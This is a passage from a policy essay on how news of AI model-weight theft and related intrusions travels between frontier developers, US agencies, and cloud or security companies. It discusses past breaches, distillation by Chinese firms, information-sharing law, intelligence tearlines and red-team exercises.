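| Chinese state use of Claude, 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September | Victims and authorities, during a ten-day investigation; the public, November | Yes, but into other organisations |
| Distillation of American models | The AI companies, as far as is known | Public complaints by April 2026; government advisory, September 2026 | No |
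| Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government, "promptly"; the public, December 2026 | No |

OpenAI's 2023 breach is the clearest case of a developer keeping an intrusion to itself. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's staff messages but hadn't reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

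OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it didn't consult the FBI before deciding that the breach posed no threat to national security. A victim's own logs are poor evidence of who an intruder works for, and the FBI might have recognised the servers or methods from another case.

In the phishing case, the first warning probably came from outside the company. Proofpoint reported in May 2024 that hackers had emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender asked for help with a technical problem and attached malware. In October, OpenAI disclosed that suspected Chinese hackers had tried this on its staff. It called the group SweetSpecter, nearly the same name Proofpoint had used. OpenAI said its filters had kept the messages out of corporate mailboxes and that industry partners had helped identify the attempts.

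In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude. It concluded that a Chinese state group was using Claude to run most of an espionage campaign against about 30 other organisations, a few of which the group got into. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Because the hackers were using its model, Anthropic could watch the campaign from the attacker's side, an advantage that usually belongs to intelligence agencies, and it passed on what it saw fairly quickly.

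Companies that distil another developer's model query it through accounts, often fraudulent ones, and don't enter the developer's network, so distillation isn't an intrusion. It is also often legitimate. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that big AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and that academics use the technique in research.

OpenAI and Anthropic complained early in 2026 that Chinese firms were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April the White House made the same accusation in a memo and promised to share intelligence with AI companies. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in an advisory. The agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, and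 DeepSeek of using four versions of Claude and five of ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

Some of that detail presumably came from the developers' records. If so, the developers gave information to the government, which combined it and shared it with the whole industry. This process took at least four months, whereas MiniMax needed less than 24 hours to redirect its questions to a new Claude model, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In fairness to the agencies, the developers already knew about the problem, and the advisory's stated purpose was to raise awareness, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*.

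The advisory also shows how careful a government has to be about attribution. It said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state had directed anything.

The cryptographic case is the best evidence that developers can reach the government when they want to. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They made the discoveries "in recent months", so the government may have known for weeks before the public did. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that, even with that preparation, a week of conflicting warnings unsettled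 the markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements.

No attacker was involved, though, and the two companies had good reason to report a mathematical discovery, because doing so makes a company look capable and responsible. Admitting that spies have copied its best model makes a company look careless, so the speed with which the discovery was reported is weak evidence of how soon a theft would be.

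### From the developer to the government

The FBI would be the natural contact for a developer that had caught hackers copying its weights. According to its cyber strategy, the FBI can send specialists within hours of a significant incident and wants all 56 of its field offices to build relationships with local companies before one happens.

A developer could also go to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which takes voluntary reports from companies, removes identifying details and passes them on. It has run exercises with the AI industry and published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents. Another option is the NSA, which FireEye's chief executive contacted directly in 2020. The NSA's AI Security Center shares threat intelligence with defence contractors.

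Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed officials and industry experts for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, and heard that companies were confused by the number of agencies they could contact. The study suggests a single federal liaison for AI developers. One candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, but the study says CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work that depends on intelligence.

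A single liaison would help a small developer more than it would help OpenAI or Anthropic, whose executives evidently know whom to call in Washington. A large developer would probably spend longer deciding whether to call than working out whom to contact.

The developer needs no special law to report the theft to the FBI, because it owns the weights and logs it would show them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 adds legal protection for companies that voluntarily share information about threats. For example, people cannot sue a company for sharing the information, and regulators cannot use it against the company's lawful activities. The Act's definition of a threat indicator includes a description of what an intruder took, which should cover stolen weights.

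In early December 2026, the cyber threat-sharing law was in force only until the 11th, under a stopgap described in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again. The law had already lapsed several times in two years, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026), although the Trump administration had repeatedly asked Congress for a multi-year renewal.

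Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the cyber information-sharing law, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Democrats take over the committee in 2027, which may end the standoff.

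A lapse in the law wouldn't stop a developer from reporting a theft, but it would give the company's lawyers something else to check first. Even while in force, the law protects only the act of sharing, so investors or customers could still sue the developer over the poor security that allowed the theft. Its protection from lawsuits also applies mainly to reports sent through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a developer that calls the FBI first may get less protection.

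A third gap concerns distillation. The law doesn't count an action as a threat if it only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. Mass distillation through fake accounts probably goes further, but a cautious lawyer could hesitate. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to say explicitly that the law covers AI developers and weaknesses specific to AI. That would help in unusual cases, but the existing wording already looks broad enough for an ordinary theft by hackers.

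Embarrassment and fear of the consequences are likely to delay a warning more than the law does. A developer might worry about losing market share, being sued, or giving officials a reason to supervise it more closely. It can also tell itself that it needs to be certain first, which is why Microsoft held information back from CISA in 2023.

AI incident-reporting laws fill only part of the gap. California's requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a report on a serious security breach within about five days.

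If the copying is still under way, the developer is better off calling the FBI early than waiting until it is certain. A false alarm would cause some embarrassment, but waiting could let the hackers finish copying the model. The FBI is also more likely to get a useful disk image from a rented server while the hackers are still using it.

### From the government to the developer

No government is publicly known to have told a frontier AI developer that spies had stolen its model, so the best guide is how the FBI treats other companies. In its strategy, the FBI says it uses intelligence to identify compromised organisations and notifies them directly, "often reaching them before they know there is a problem". It lists defence contractors, advanced technology firms and research institutions among foreign spies' targets, but doesn't single out AI developers.

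CISA plays a smaller part, as it did in the Salt Typhoon case. When it knows only the internet address of a vulnerable machine, it can make an internet provider identify the owner. That power is limited to systems related to critical infrastructure, and it is unclear how many of an AI developer's machines would qualify. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, proposes making AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for helping it.

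American law gives the government broad authority to warn a victim but only a qualified duty to do so. A federal statute on victims' rights requires investigators to identify the victims of a crime as soon as they can without interfering with the investigation. That condition leaves them a lot of discretion, and the statute is aimed at law enforcement, not at a spy agency that learns of the theft abroad. Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people of plans to kill, kidnap or seriously injure them, but it doesn't cover plans to copy their files.

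Suppose an American agency has recruited an engineer in a foreign military laboratory, who reports that a model stolen from a Californian company arrived there in March. Perhaps 20 people in the laboratory know this. If the agency warns the company, and the company suddenly changes its credentials and starts examining its March logs, thieves who are still in its network will see that somebody has talked and can investigate those 20 people.

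Intelligence agencies normally warn people without revealing a source by writing a "tearline", a declassified passage that conveys the useful part of a report. For a stolen model, the tearline might tell the company to look for unusual transfers from its clusters in the first quarter. The company could act on that, but it couldn't tell how seriously to take the warning. Adding the month and the name of the model would make the warning more convincing, but it would also put the engineer who supplied the information at greater risk.

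Officials could also share the full details with a few employees who hold security clearances. But those employees couldn't repeat them to the colleagues who run the logging systems, and they would need a secure room for the briefing. Mitch and colleagues note that Google already handles classified information, while newer companies may lack the facilities.

Model weights also make secrecy more tempting than usual. A warning can't get stolen weights back, so an agency might conclude that telling the company would do little good and risk losing a valuable source. If it said nothing, it could keep listening and learn what the other government does with the model.

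The argument for waiting to warn the developer has a serious weakness, because the thieves may still be in the network. A developer that doesn't know about the first theft will leave the same hole open for the next model, which may be much more capable. An agency should therefore warn the developer quickly if the thieves might still have access. It has a stronger case for waiting if it knows they have gone, but it will rarely know that without asking the developer.

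The agency may not even know whom to warn. If it hears only that hackers have obtained "the American model", it could send the same tearline to every plausible developer. Mitch and colleagues sketch how this could work for a phishing campaign. The intelligence agencies write the tearline, a lead agency sends it to the AI companies, and each company searches its network and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, and the intelligence agencies then give more detail to the companies that found something.

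A developer's report that it searched and found nothing is only moderately useful. Suppose five developers are equally likely to be the victim, and a search has a 50% chance of finding traces of a real theft. If three of them search and find nothing, the chance that the victim is one of the other two rises only from 40% to 57%. Clearing a company would take a much more reliable search, which depends on the company's logs.

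A warning also has to reach the right person. The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee in 2015 went to a help-desk contractor, and some telephone carriers learned about Salt Typhoon from a newspaper. The bureau now says it wants to know the right contacts in advance. For an AI developer, those should be a named security executive and a deputy, with a way to confirm that the caller is genuine. Email would be a poor choice because intruders who can reach the weights may well be reading it. If the agency suspects an insider, it would also have to make sure its contact isn't a friend of the suspect.

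If the victim is foreign, the warning also has to pass between countries. The FBI has more than 20 cyber specialists in embassies and works with allied services, but an American agency that learned a French developer's model had been stolen would probably go to the French authorities first. In 2014 the Dutch similarly warned the US government about an intrusion at the State Department, and the warning arrived in time to be useful. But the United States was an exceptionally well-equipped ally, and the victim was part of its own government.

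### From a cloud supplier or security company

A cloud supplier that suspected a model had been stolen would obviously contact the developer first, because the developer is its customer. Their security teams probably speak often, and the contract normally sets out how to report a breach. Confidentiality wouldn't prevent the warning, since the data belongs to the developer. The supplier might hesitate if it wasn't sure the transfer was a theft, but it could settle that by asking the developer.

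Telling the government is harder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that store data or carry messages for the public from volunteering a customer's records to the government without consent. Its exceptions include emergencies that threaten someone's life and disclosures that protect the supplier's own rights or property. The supplier's contract may add limits. Legal and contractual restrictions like these slowed Microsoft's sharing with the government in the Storm-0558 case.

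The 2015 information-sharing law matters more for a supplier than for the developer. It lets companies share threat indicators despite other laws, so it can override the older restriction. If it lapses, a supplier that finds signs of theft may have to wait for the developer's consent or a court order. The developer could remove most of this problem by agreeing in its contract that the supplier may give the FBI specified records if it suspects someone is stealing model weights.

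Some AI developers may not want their cloud supplier to study traffic around their most valuable files, let alone decide when to call the police, because the supplier can also be a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models of their own. A narrow contract clause that covers login records and transfer volumes, but excludes the model weights and customers' conversations, would limit what the supplier could learn.

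A security company would face a different problem if it found part of a stolen model in another client's network. Its contract with that client, such as a university, probably requires confidentiality, and the university may not want anyone to know that hackers used its machines. The investigators also may not know whose model it is. They could ask the university for permission to send technical details to the FBI, or describe the file to several AI companies without saying where they found it. If they waited for proof, as Volexity did with its suspicions about SolarWinds, the developer might hear nothing for months.

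The September advisory recommended sharing intelligence across AI developers, cloud platforms and the companies that resell access to models. The agencies cited networks that ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once, which no single company could see in full. But SecureWorld notes that the advisory didn't specify who would bring the companies together or what legal protection they would have. A delay in settling those questions lets distillers copy some more of the developers' output, but after a weight theft, it could let the supplier's logs expire.

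### Would more channels help?

The most common proposal is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs let companies in one industry, often competitors, exchange warnings. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan for AI called for one. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still recommended that the Department of Homeland Security establish it. In September 2026, SecureWorld wrote that competing AI companies had no established mechanism for the sharing the advisory recommended. An AI ISAC had apparently not started work by then.

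SecureWorld's description is a little too bleak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The information technology industry's older ISAC could also set up a group for AI developers. But there is still no dependable exchange that includes cloud suppliers and the government and has agreed legal terms.

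Mitch and colleagues support more sharing, but they also give the strongest reasons to doubt that it will help much. Extra information can overwhelm a security team and hide the one warning that matters. Companies have barely used many of the platforms the government set up. In a 2019 survey that the RAND team cites, only 17% of practitioners said ISACs were their main source of threat information. Companies also complain that officials send them technical details available elsewhere, when they would rather know which states are targeting them and how hard.

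A more basic objection is that a warning channel is no use until someone notices the theft. In an invented example, a stolen model goes unnoticed for an average of 12 months, and the first party to notice takes another month to warn the others, who therefore learn of the theft after 13 months. Cutting the last month to a single day would reduce that total by about 7%, while halving the time to detection would reduce it by 46%. On those numbers, a developer with one spare engineer should assign that engineer to logging before sending anyone to information-sharing meetings.

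However, the objection depends on detection coming before sharing. In several cases, organisations had separate clues that none of them could interpret alone. The Justice Department, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks each saw something odd in SolarWinds' software before FireEye explained it. If they had shared their suspicions earlier, the intrusion might have been discovered sooner.

A hypothetical example shows how much sharing clues could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that spies have stolen a certain model. The developer then finds an unexplained transfer, its cloud supplier sees a strange login, and an intelligence agency overhears a vague boast. If the clues are independent, and each is five times as likely after a theft as without one, then one clue raises the chance of theft to about 5%, two raise it to 20%, and all three raise it to 56%. Each organisation could therefore reasonably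 ignore its own clue, even when the combined evidence is too strong to ignore.

Real clues would be weaker evidence than this if one harmless event could explain several of them. A new data centre, for example, might produce both a large transfer and some unfamiliar logins. An exchange that accepted every 5% suspicion would also collect many false alarms. It would need analysts to compare the reports, and participants willing to share tentative suspicions without fearing that a rival or a regulator would use them. That would be hard to achieve among companies that compete so fiercely.

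To recognise a stolen model, a government also needs to know something about it before the theft. The Cipher Brief's contributor warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American officials do. An analyst who sees a code name in an intercepted message can't tell that it refers to an unreleased model unless somebody has supplied the name. Developers could give a small group of officials each model's internal name, approximate file size and a few identifying features.

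That list would attract spies. The Salt Typhoon hackers stole a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring, and a catalogue of America's secret models would show spies what to steal. Officials would have to keep it small and out of any widely shared database. They might also ask each developer only for what an analyst would need to recognise its latest model, and delete the entry once the model is released.

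Mitch and colleagues propose government "red teams", staff who attack a network with its owner's permission. These teams would probably do more than another forum, because they can use classified knowledge of how foreign spies work and can keep trying for months. CISA's team once spent about eight months testing a federal agency. A similar team could try to copy a dummy file the size of a frontier model out of a developer's cluster.

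Developers may be reluctant to let government hackers into their networks, and the government is short of people who can do this work. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with open exercises, in which the attackers and the developer's security staff work side by side. A later, unannounced exercise could also test how a warning travels. If the developer detected the intrusion, the organisers could time how long it took to call the FBI. If it didn't, they could give an official a deliberately vague tearline about the "theft" and time how long it took to reach someone at the developer who could check the logs.
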